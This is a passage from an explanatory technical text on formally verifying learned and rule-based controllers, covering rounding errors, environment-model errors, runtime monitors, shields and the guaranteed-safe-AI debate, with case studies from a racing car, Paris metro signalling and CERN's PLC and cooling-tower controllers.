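Teuber and colleagues describe the general condition as a game in which one player picks an action from the envelope and an opponent then changes it by up to δ. The envelope is robust if the first player always has an action that stays safe whatever the opponent does. The condition on the network is stricter, because the action it chooses must be safe under every such change.

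VerSAILLE's earlier envelope for cruise control failed the robustness test because it assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the gap is 10.01 metres and the brakes deliver only 4.99 metres per second squared, the car needs 10.02 metres and crashes. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it safe again.

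Once the network has been proved safe with a margin of δ, a program called Daisy converts it to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value with a set number of binary digits. Daisy uses enough digits to keep the total rounding error below δ, so the safety proof covers the converted network too.

| Network | Proof without error | Proof with error | Conversion | Bits needed at uniform precision |
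|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

Allowing for errors made the proof for the continuous cruise controller take more than four times as long, although the paper concludes that it adds no significant overhead. That conclusion does hold for the cruise controller with three actions. Engineers run the proof only once per network, so even the slowest case is acceptable. The conversion saved less than might be expected. For continuous cruise control, Daisy needed 32 bits to guarantee an error below 1.0, which suggests that its worst-case estimate is far above the actual errors.

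The backward search avoids part of the rounding problem because it runs the network. But it has to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer, and its calculations with sets of states still involve rounding.

### Wrong verdicts and proofs that can be checked

Rounding can also affect the verifier. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of its linear solver, it measured the accumulated error and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most runs needed at most two corrections. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence but don't guarantee soundness, so the 2017 results are not strictly proofs.

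Anyone can detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong "proved" result may go unnoticed for years, even in the competitions, unless somebody finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench tests for such errors with networks that its developers trained to contain known counterexamples, hidden from the usual search methods. Any verifier that reports the property as proved on one of these networks is wrong, and the benchmark has exposed bugs in established tools this way.

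A verifier can make its positive answers checkable too, by writing a proof that a much smaller program can follow. For a ReLU network, such a proof is a list of cases, each with the inequalities that lead to a contradiction. A short example is the proof that the pump network, 2·max(0, 2 − x) − 2·max(0, 1 − x), never adds more than 2 units at any level x ≥ 0. The proof starts by assuming that the pump does add more than 2 units at some such level.

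| First neuron | Second neuron | Levels | Pump adds | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≤ 1 | 2 | 2 is not more than 2 |
| active | inactive | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 4 − 2x | twice x ≥ 1 gives 2x ≥ 2, so the pump adds at most 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x ≥ 2 | 0 | 0 is not more than 2 |
| inactive | active | x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1 | no such level | the two conditions add up to 0 ≥ 1 |

The checker confirms that the list covers all four combinations, multiplies each inequality by the stated number and adds up the results. This needs no search or clever algorithm, and is simple enough to do in exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, so a verifier that splits neurons can always produce such a list in principle.

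Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can now produce them. The 2017 figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to check such a proof for a controller with 300 neurons. When checking the property about a distant, slower intruder, Reluplex split neurons about 37,000 times per network, which leaves about 37,000 cases to refute. Each network has around 13,000 weights, so checking one case takes on the order of 13,000 multiplications, and checking them all takes about 500 million. In exact arithmetic this would take minutes, while the original search took an average of 2.7 hours. A real proof would be longer, because it must also justify the tighter bounds that the verifier derived during the search.

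The number of cases limits this approach more than the number of neurons does. A proof with a billion cases would need about 27,000 times as much checking as the one above, and could be hard to store. Even a checked proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, so a deployed controller would also need an error margin like δ.

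## How errors in the environment model affect a proof

Every verifier assumes the environment model is correct, so a more powerful verifier would not have prevented the tank from running dry at a demand of 2 units.

### Five kinds of error

The same tank can go wrong in other ways, even with demand back at 0 or 1.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Demand reaches 2 units, not 1 | Level 2 drops to 0 |
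| Missing variable | A neighbour's pump shares the supply pipe and sometimes halves the flow | The tank recovers more slowly but stays safe |
| Missing behaviour | The pump fails to start | Level 1 drops to 0 |
| Imperfect sensing | The gauge reads one level too high | The pump stays off at level 1, which drops to 0 |
| Wrong property | The outlet is above level 1 | The tank counts as safe, but no water comes out |

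A modelling error doesn't always cause a failure, as the halved flow shows, but it means the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safety.

The bridge model probably contains several of these errors. Gross took the decay rates for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier study of stay cables and made up the rest. The model also has no variable for floods and assumes that each bridge decays independently, although all three cross the same river. A flood that washes out foundations could damage all three in one year, and the budget can't cover three replacements in that time.

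An unrepaired bridge in the model also loses at most one condition level per year. Since every bridge starts at level 7 or higher, none can fail in the first six years. But Gross's introduction cites the collapses in Minneapolis, Genoa and Dresden as evidence that bridges can fail without warning. If each bridge had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a sudden collapse, the probability of at least one in 20 years would be 5.8% under any maintenance policy, which is more than the 3.55% computed for all failures together.

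Measurements from the real system can reveal most of these errors, but they can't reveal that the property being verified is wrong. Even if the platelet model matched a real blood bank perfectly, its "empty" label would still miss days with unmet demand.

### How small errors add up

In a probabilistic model, a wrong parameter changes the distribution of the next state. The total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a bridge has a 10% chance of losing a level in the model and a 10.5% chance in reality, the distance is 0.005.

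Suppose this distance is at most e in every state. To see how far off the probability of a failure within H steps can be, imagine running the model and the real system side by side:

1. Both start in the same state.
2. Two distributions at distance e agree on all but a share e of their probability. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states together so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − e, while each still follows its own distribution.
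3. As long as the two states are equal, the next step works in the same way. The two runs are therefore identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ.
4. If one run fails and the other doesn't, they must have separated at some step. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

For small e, the bound 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ is slightly less than H × e. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general version that also covers continuous variables, and shows that no smaller bound holds for all systems. In its example, one system never fails and the other fails with probability e in every step, so their probabilities of failing within H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

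For the bridges, e = 0.005 and H = 20 give 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The computed failure probability is 3.55%, so the true one could be from 0 to about 13%. To guarantee that the true probability is below 5%, e would have to be under about 0.0007.

Even 0.005 is hard to achieve, because it applies to all three bridges together, so each bridge's yearly distribution has to be right to within about 0.0017. If the true probability of losing a level is 10%, estimating it that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 bridge-years of observations. A national inventory might supply that for an average bridge, but nobody can collect it for a single bridge.

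### Why the bound is pessimistic

The bound counts every case where the two runs diverge as a possible failure. But in the bridge model, a wrong step usually leaves a bridge only one level lower than predicted, and the controller can still order a repair the next year.

In the blood bank example with three stock levels, the policy that orders only when stock is low had a 3.6% probability of running out within three steps. We now assume that each row of the model can be off by up to e = 0.01.

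| Assumption about the errors | Highest probability of running out |
|---|---|
| No errors | 3.6% |
| Only the probabilities of existing transitions are wrong | 4.1% |
| Stock can also fall from ample to empty in one day | 6.5% |
| General bound, 3.6% + (1 − 0.99³) | 6.6% |

The general bound is nearly exact if the model omits a direct route to failure, but much too high if the model contains every possible transition. In that second case, an error of 0.01 can only make the existing routes slightly more likely. A model with an interval of probabilities for each existing transition gives the 4.1% directly.

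*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) improves the bound in another way. It groups equivalent states into classes, measures e only on moves between classes, and multiplies e by the expected number of such moves before the outcome is settled. The bound is therefore much smaller for a system that stays in one class for long periods. It would probably improve little for the bridge model, because the year is part of that model's state and changes at every step.

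Bian and Abate also give a case where the exact answer is known. They modelled the weather at a resort, divided humidity into 1,000 cells and computed the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The result was off by 0.0004, while their bound allowed 0.003. (By their own condition on the number of cells, the bound should be 0.006.)

### Learning the intervals from data

Engineers usually get the intervals by counting transitions. If an engineer has observed a state 500 times and seen it move to the next level down 50 times, standard statistical methods give an interval around 10% that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. To be 99.9% confident in the whole model, the engineer has to divide the allowed 0.1% chance of error among all the intervals, which makes each one wider.

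The chain for the trained bridge policy has 227,468 transitions, but most of their probabilities are products of a few yearly decay rates because the bridges decay independently. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses this kind of structure. Its running example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels, and v₁ and v₂ are known weights that depend on the rover's position.

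With made-up numbers, suppose the rover uses only channel 1 at position A, and the data put that channel's success rate, θ₁, between 0.80 and 0.90. At position B it uses both channels equally, and the data put the average of θ₁ and θ₂ between 0.85 and 0.95. Then θ₂ must be at least 2 × 0.85 − 0.90 = 0.80. The success rate at a position where the rover uses only channel 2 is therefore between 0.80 and 1, even if the rover has never been there. A method that treats every transition separately would have to allow anything from 0 to 1 at that position.

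Finding the best policy for the exact set of possible parameters is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace that set with simpler sets that contain it. On models with up to 1.7 million states, they report much tighter results than separate intervals give.

The method can also reveal that a model is wrong. If the data at position A had put θ₁ below 0.60, θ₂ would have to be at least 1.1, which is impossible. When no parameter values fit all the intervals, either the assumed formula is wrong or the data were unrepresentative by chance, which has a probability of at most 0.1% at 99.9% confidence. Separate intervals would not reveal this conflict, because each is plausible alone.

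### Transitions that nobody has seen

Counting works less well for missing behaviours. If a transition has probability p or more, the chance that it never appears in y samples is at most (1 − p)ʸ (*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, 2026). If a given transition doesn't appear in 3,000 samples, an engineer can be about 95% sure that its probability is below 0.001, but can't rule out a probability of one in a million.

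Over a limited time, such a rare transition adds little risk, but without a time limit it can change the answer completely. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, for Markov decision processes in general, samples alone can't certify that a system reaches its goal with probability 1. Certification becomes possible if someone knows a minimum probability that every existing transition exceeds, but this minimum has to come from knowledge of the system, not from the samples.

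If a transition's probability interval starts at zero, the transition may not exist. When a requirement concerns the probability of reaching a target, a verifier can try the worst value. More complicated requirements, such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a repair", may depend on which transitions exist, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that verification then becomes a kind of game against the environment. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods often avoid this by assuming that the possible next states are known in advance, which is the same assumption that failed for the sudden bridge collapse.

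### A racing car with verified controllers

Few studies have measured how a verified controller performs on the real machine. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues did this in *Case Study* (2019) with a small autonomous racing car that drives through hallways. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, and a neural network turns 21 of these distances into a steering command. The car runs at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

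The researchers trained 12 such networks with two reinforcement learning methods, DDPG and the newer TD3. They tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. Their verifier, Verisig, proved this for seven networks, ran out of time on four and crashed on one.

They then tested each network on ten drives in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Shiny surfaces sometimes reflected a laser ray away, so the LiDAR detected no wall in that direction. The researchers therefore ran the experiment twice, once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with the hallway as it was.

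| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 4 not verified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 not verified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

For the verified networks, the proof predicts no crashes at all. With the surfaces covered, 6 of their 70 runs still ended in one, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults that they couldn't fully remove. The real test was also easier to pass than the property, since a run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall. (Part of the 0.3 metres presumably allows for the size of the car.)

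With the reflective surfaces covered, 91% of the runs with verified networks were safe, compared with 90% of the runs with the other networks. These results support the claim that the model was fairly accurate without reflections, but not the stronger conclusion by Ivanov and colleagues that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in that case. In the unmodified hallway, the training method was a much better predictor of safety than the proof. One verified DDPG network crashed in all ten runs and the other in eight.

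The effort required for the proof did give a warning that the verdict alone did not. Verisig had to cut the starting range into slices and verify each one separately. Slices of 0.5 centimetres were small enough for the verified TD3 networks, but the two verified DDPG networks needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, which suggests that they react strongly to small changes in their input.

The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. The share of safe runs fell to 24% for one of the verified DDPG networks and to 75% and 83% for two verified TD3 networks. They couldn't train a network that handled the missing rays reliably. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), instead builds a model of the LiDAR noise from data so that a verifier can account for the noise.

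### Proofs that allow for sensing errors

A proof can include sensing errors by treating them as another disturbance. If n(t) is the error at step t, the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t) + n(t)), w(t)),

and the proof has to cover every allowed sequence of errors as well as every sequence of disturbances.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, present RoVer-CoRe, a program that verifies controllers for systems in continuous time. It puts a grid over the states and works backwards from the failures. For each state, it computes how close the system can come to failure if errors in the state estimate are always as harmful as possible. If the controller is too complicated for an exact calculation, the program uses bounds on the controller's output. For a neural network, these bounds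 come from α,β-CROWN.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The researchers measured the network's errors on a set of test images and asked how large a range of errors the controller can tolerate. The proof succeeded for a range that covers up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

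The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 300. If the camera delivers ten images per second and the errors are independent, a 20-second run has a 47% chance of including at least one error outside the range. The proof covers only runs without such an error. A single bad image would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, though, because the proof allows for the worst error within the range at every moment. The test images came from the flight simulator X-Plane, so errors from a real camera in rain or low sun may be larger.

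The calculation takes at most two seconds per controller, so it is practical to try many. When Lin and colleagues raised the coverage to 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but other settings of its two steering parameters were safe.

Their second example is a rover that drives at night on the Moon and estimates its position from camera images. The error in this estimate grows by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second the headlights are off. Turning them on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. RoVer-CoRe computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and therefore when it must turn the headlights on. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state, but these missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely all push in the same harmful direction.

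All of this assumes that the errors stay within a known range. Lin and colleagues argue that this assumption only reduces precision, because the range can always be made wide enough. On the racing car, however, a reflected ray can produce a reading of 5 metres, the LiDAR's maximum, when the wall is half a metre away. A range wide enough to include this error would allow almost any reading, and the proof would most likely fail. The method also depends on a grid, which is practical only for a few state variables, and its numerical solution has small errors.

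### Testing the model against recorded data

An engineer can test a model before relying on it. In *reachset conformance*, each test records the starting state, the inputs and the measured outputs of the real system. A verifier computes the set of outputs that the model allows at each moment, given the same start and inputs. The model conforms if, in every test, each measurement lies inside the set for that moment. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses this definition to fit models of physical robots.

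If a measurement falls outside the range the model allows, the engineer widens the model's disturbances until the measurement fits. For example, if the records for the tank with real-valued levels include a step with a demand of 1.3 units, widening W from 0–1 to 0–1.3 makes the model conform again. The proof still succeeds, with the levels from 0.7 to 3 as the new invariant. It would fail only if the upper limit of W had to be raised to 2 to fit the records.

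Widening the disturbances more than necessary makes proofs harder, so fitting programs look for the smallest sets that contain all the data. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* shows that, for linear systems, finding these sets is a linear program. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, extend the method to robots that touch objects. Their models allow for uncertainty in both the motion and the moment of contact. They tested these models on two robots with three joints each.

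*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that a safety property transfers from the model to the real system exactly when the model is fully conformant. But an engineer can check conformance only on the recorded samples and can't prove it in general. If 300 new test runs, chosen at random from normal operation, all stay inside the predicted sets, the probability that another such run leaves them is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to the conditions the runs were drawn from, so tests in the covered hallway would have shown little about the shiny one.

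### Monitors that check the model

A runtime monitor tests the model while the system runs. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer designed ModelPlex, the tool that VerSAILLE relies on, to derive such monitors from the same model that the safety proof uses. After each control cycle, the monitor checks whether the latest measurements could result from the previous state and the chosen action under the model. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitor's formula is correct, so as long as the check succeeds, the model allows the observed steps and the safety proof applies to them.

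The cruise control proof assumed that the car in front never changes its speed. Suppose the gap is 25 metres and closes at 10 metres per second, and the controller coasts for a second. The model predicts a gap of 15 metres and an unchanged closing speed. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared during that second, the sensors report a gap of 13 metres that closes at 14 metres per second. The monitor detects the mismatch too late to prevent a collision. Even if the car in front stops braking immediately, the car behind needs 19.6 metres to match its speed and has only 13.

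With ten checks per second, the monitor would detect the braking at a gap of about 24 metres. The car would then need less than 11 metres, provided that the car in front brakes no further. Monitoring therefore works only if the system can still be brought to safety from any state where the model becomes wrong. It also depends on the sensors, so a monitor that uses the same faulty LiDAR as the controller may miss an error that makes a wall look like open space. Because real measurements never match a prediction exactly, the monitor needs a tolerance, which causes false alarms if it is too narrow and missed errors if it is too wide.

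### Switching to a simple backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, runs two controllers. A complex one, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. A switch hands control to a simple one, which has a safety proof, before the system leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller is based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

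The complex controller needs no proof, which avoids the difficulty of verifying large networks. But the backup's proof and the calculation of when to switch both still depend on an environment model. If both controllers use the same pump and the pump fails to start, switching to the backup does not help.

Some tasks also lack a safe backup. A car can usually brake, and a thermostat can fall back on a fixed rule. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove a dose already given, so the system would have to switch to the backup before the pump gives a harmful dose.

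### Shields that block unsafe actions

A safety shield replaces every action that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the tank's pump can add 0, 1 or 2 units and demand is 0 or 1. The shield allows an action only if the next level is certain to be between 1 and 4.

| Level | Pump may add |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The shield allows at least one action at every level, so the tank stays safe whatever action the network outputs. In a probabilistic model, a shield can block actions whose risk is above a limit. In the blood bank example, when stock is low, waiting has a 50% risk of an empty store and ordering has a 10% risk, so a limit of 20% per day would block waiting but allow ordering.

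If the gauge can be off by one level, the shield has to account for every level that fits the reading. At a reading of 2, the true level could be 1, 2 or 3, and adding 1 unit is the only action allowed at all three. If the gauge can be off by two levels, a reading of 3 could mean any level from 1 to 4, and no single action is allowed at all four, so a shield that uses only the latest reading can't guarantee safety.

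A shield also inherits every error in the model it comes from. If the true risk of ordering at low stock is 30%, the shield in the example still allows it. Computing a shield requires working out the consequences of every action in every state, so it faces the same growth in the number of states as verification. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete settings.

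### Can anyone build a good enough model?

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a safety specification, a "world model" that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Most of the resulting dispute concerns very capable systems, but the disagreement over world models applies to narrow controllers too.

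For a narrow controller, the proponents' best argument is that the world model only has to include everything that can really happen, even if it is otherwise inaccurate, and a narrow job limits what can happen. The proof for the tank holds as long as demand stays within W, even if the model is wrong about the demand every day.

Engineers can also change the system to fit the model. A narrow outlet pipe limits the demand on the tank to what can flow through it, however people behave. In the racing car experiment, covering the reflective surfaces raised the share of safe runs across all 12 networks from 63% to 91%. Monitors and backup controllers can then handle some of the remaining departures from the model.

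Critics reply that nobody can prove that a model contains everything that can happen. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. The results on learning from samples support part of this argument, because they show that data can't rule out rare transitions without an extra assumption. Widening the model helps only partly, because the proof fails once the model is too wide. The racing car also supports the critics. It drove alone in an empty hallway with known dimensions, and its builders knew about the reflections and covered most of them, but the verified networks still crashed in 9% of their runs.

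The strength of each argument depends on where the model's limits come from. A pipe's width, a motor's power or a valve's stroke puts a hard limit on a disturbance, and an engineer can inspect the part. For systems built mostly from such parts, the proponents' position seems reasonable, although the parts wear out and need continued inspection. Limits on a patient's metabolism or on the demand for blood after a road accident have to come from past data, because neither is engineered. A proof that relies on those limits may still be well worth having, but it can't be more certain than the statistics behind them.

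## Case reports from infrastructure

Railway engineers have used formal methods on rule-based controllers since the 1980s, and some of the resulting software has run for more than 25 years. Experience with learned controllers is much shorter and comes mostly from prototypes.

### Train control in Paris

Work began in 1977 on SACEM, a computer system that protects trains on the RER A suburban line in Paris. Its software ran to more than 60,000 lines. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes how the operator, RATP, became worried about the software's safety. Working with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, engineers described the finished code in Z, a notation based on sets and logic. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before passenger service began in 1989.

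These 20 unsafe scenarios are good evidence for formal methods because a rigorous conventional process had already missed them, at a rate of roughly one per 3,000 lines of code. More testing might have caught some of them, but nobody can say how many.

RATP and its partners then turned Abrial's next language, B, into an industrial tool. Matra Transport used it for the safety-critical software of line 14, the city's first driverless metro, which opened in 1998. In the B method, people prove the program correct while they write it:

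1. The programmer describes the variables, an invariant and the operations that change the variables.
2. For each operation, the tool generates a proof obligation: if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards.
3. The programmer rewrites the description in smaller steps towards real code, and proves that each version agrees with the one before.
4. A translator turns the last version into the programming language Ada.

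For example, let n be the number of trains in a section of track, with the invariant n ≤ 1. The operation "admit a train" adds 1 to n and is allowed only if n = 0. The proof obligation is that n = 0 implies n + 1 ≤ 1, which is true. If the programmer forgets the condition, the obligation becomes "n ≤ 1 implies n + 1 ≤ 1". This is false for n = 1, so the mistake shows up as a failed proof.

A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports that the project involved 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 8.1% of the obligations automatically. People guided the remaining proofs, about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per working day. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because the two figures count different parts of the software. The proofs covered only the safety-critical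 functions.

The proofs also extend only as far as the Ada code. To catch errors in its execution, Matra ran the software on a coded processor, which attaches a check code to every value. A hardware fault almost always breaks the match between value and code, and the system then brings the train to a safe stop.

### What 25 years without a known bug are worth

In a newsgroup post, Claude Defour quotes slides from 2010 stating that the line 14 software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* claims more than 25 years of reliability, but this claim isn't independent because CLEARSY sells Atelier B, the tool used for the proofs.

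Even if the claim is entirely correct, the record is too short to show that the software is safe enough. Twenty-five years is about 219,000 hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, zero failures in that time show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/219,000, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The strictest level in the safety standards requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over a thousand times lower. Counting 50 trains separately would still leave this upper bound about 27 times too high. Confidence in such a low rate has to come mainly from the proof and the development process.

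These cases don't isolate the effect of the proof. Line 14 also had extensive tests, a coded processor and a careful customer, and nobody built a version without the proof for comparison. SACEM comes closer to such a comparison because engineers examined the same code before and after the formal work.

The slides that Defour quotes also mention a train controller that failed despite a complete proof. The software met its specification, but engineers had derived that specification from an older system of wired logic, and it was wrong. Trains couldn't stop precisely at the station. The account is second-hand and gives few details, but the fault is of the same type as the "empty" label in the platelet model.

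### Interlockings and track data

An interlocking sets switches and signals so that two trains never receive conflicting routes. When RATP began replacing its relay-based interlockings in 2001, it tried B again but found it not fully adequate, because signalling engineers were unfamiliar with the language and no supplier used it for computerized interlockings. RATP instead chose Petri nets, a graphical notation, and checked the programs with a model checker.

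Since 2010, RATP has also verified suppliers' software itself. Its tool translates the source code into a model and proves properties by k-induction, which extends proof by invariant. The tool checks the first k steps directly, then proves that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it holds in the next one. According to Bonvoisin, this checking reveals unexpected unsafe scenarios, among other things.

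The same software often runs on several rail lines with different data about track and signals, and a proof about the software is no help if the data are wrong. Siemens and the University of Düsseldorf used a model checker to test such data against the assumptions of the proof. For a metro project in San Juan, the check took 17 minutes and found four false formulas. Validating data the older way took about six months.

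In 2017 RATP was still aiming for a complete proof from hazards down to code and data. Some safety constraints for its interchangeable train-control systems were supported only by expert review, because suppliers kept their reasoning secret. RATP started a project to derive these constraints formally, so that future suppliers wouldn't misread them.

### Industrial controllers at CERN

Factories and laboratories run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A PLC is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program, and sets outputs. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has more than 3,000 PLCs, according to slides by Fernandez Adiego.

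CERN's engineers check the critical programs with their own tool, PLCverif. CERN released the current version internally in 2019 and as open source in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). The tool translates a program into a graph of its possible steps, removes parts that don't affect the property being checked, and passes the rest to a model checker. A typical property is that if two signals are true at some point in a cycle, a third must be true at the end of that cycle.

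The model checker lets every sensor input take any value in every cycle. A proof therefore holds whatever the plant does, but the checker also raises false alarms for sensor readings that no real plant would produce.

*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a rival tool, criticizes two limits of PLCverif. PLCverif's main model checker covers only a fixed number of cycles. The one without that restriction runs into state explosion when a program contains timers or counters, because a single 16-bit counter can multiply the number of states by 65,536.

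CERN has applied the tool to two systems that keep people away from particle beams:

| | Super Proton Synchrotron, CERN | FAIR facility, GSI (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Protects people in the accelerator's access zones | Keeps people out of areas exposed to beams |
| Program | One program, configured differently for each zone | One highly configurable program |
| Faults found | Some in the code, some in the specification | Discrepancies with the requirements, since corrected |
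| Main difficulty | State explosion in the larger functions | Library functions with hidden source code |

The configurations are a strong reason to use a model checker. Forty yes/no settings would allow about a trillion variants of a program, far too many to test, but a model checker can treat the settings as additional unknown inputs. Fernandez Adiego, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found the faults in the Synchrotron program before commissioning (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, 2022). *ESBMC-PLC+* reports that some of these faults had passed manual review, although it wrongly describes the system as a beam interlock.

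In the GSI project, GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team developed the program and another verified it, each working independently. This separation guards against a developer misreading a requirement and then verifying the program against the same misreading.

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) also reports that the verification team added its own versions of the hidden library functions, such as the emergency stop, to PLCverif. The proof therefore assumes that these versions behave like the manufacturer's originals.

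Neither case shows how often such projects fail. Most of the people who report on PLCverif developed it, just as CLEARSY and RATP promoted B. Teams that give up on a proof also have little reason to publish. One of RATP's own managers mentioned its trouble with B for interlockings in a talk, and the account of trains stopping badly comes from a newsgroup. Many similar cases may have gone unreported.

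### A neural network for the cooling towers

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, gives off heat that cooling towers release into the air. Hot water enters each tower at the top while air rises from below. A tower has three modes: ventilation, with the fan on; showering, where water falls through the tower with the fan off; and bypass, where water skips the tower. The controller picks the mode and fan speed. It must keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little electricity as possible.

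Model predictive control suits this task. At each step, it uses a model of the tower to predict the effects of different actions and chooses the lowest-cost plan that stays within the limits. But this takes more memory and computing time than a PLC has available. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) therefore examined a small neural network that imitates the predictive controller. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

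They checked six properties with PLCverif, the general solver Z3 and the network verifier nnenum. The times for the first two are averages over several checks.

| Property | Result | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network can select each mode | true | 82 min | 8 min | under 1 s |
| The fan can reach each speed range | true | 103 min | 29 min | under 1 s |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100% | false | 41 min | 17 min | not possible |
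| Higher temperatures don't end ventilation mode | false | 2.4 min | 12 min | under 1 s |
| The calculation of the mode never overflows | true | 11 s | not possible | not possible |
| A small change in temperature doesn't change the mode | false | 59 min | 47 min | not possible |

The last failure is harmless in itself, because a controller that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere. The failures for fan speed and rising temperature are more serious because they contradict what the engineers wanted. Only the overflow result proves that something undesirable never happens.

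The fan speed assertion printed in the paper lacks the "not" that begins the other five, so it means nearly the opposite of the requirement. It also gives speeds as fractions, while the assertion about speed ranges uses percentages. These errors may only be misprints. When the researchers entered the temperatures from one counterexample into the manufacturer's PLC simulator, the original program did violate the fan speed requirement.

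The researchers also tested every input. They allowed one decimal place per temperature, which gives 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and a test program ran through all of them in under five minutes. If the deployed controller rounds its inputs in the same way, this test is as conclusive as a proof for any property of a single input. Two decimal places would give about 261 million combinations, and the same test would take over three days.

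nnenum was by far the fastest of the three verifiers, but it couldn't process the network as written. The researchers had to remove the last step of the mode calculation and split the network in two, so nnenum couldn't check a property that involves both mode and fan speed. PLCverif needed no such changes because it works on the PLC program itself.

All six properties are open-loop, so a network could satisfy them and still deliver water that is too warm. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left closed-loop verification to future work.

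### What runs on the real equipment

The verified network was a preliminary version, and *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) states in capital letters that it is not deployed. The real towers have used an improved conventional controller since 2020. It runs three fans at 70% each, for example, where the old one ran two at full speed and one at half. CERN's *Controls Optimization* lists predictive control only as a later step for other types of plant. *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN* (Schofield, September 2025) still described classical control as dominant there, though CERN had recently installed a predictive controller in one ventilation system.

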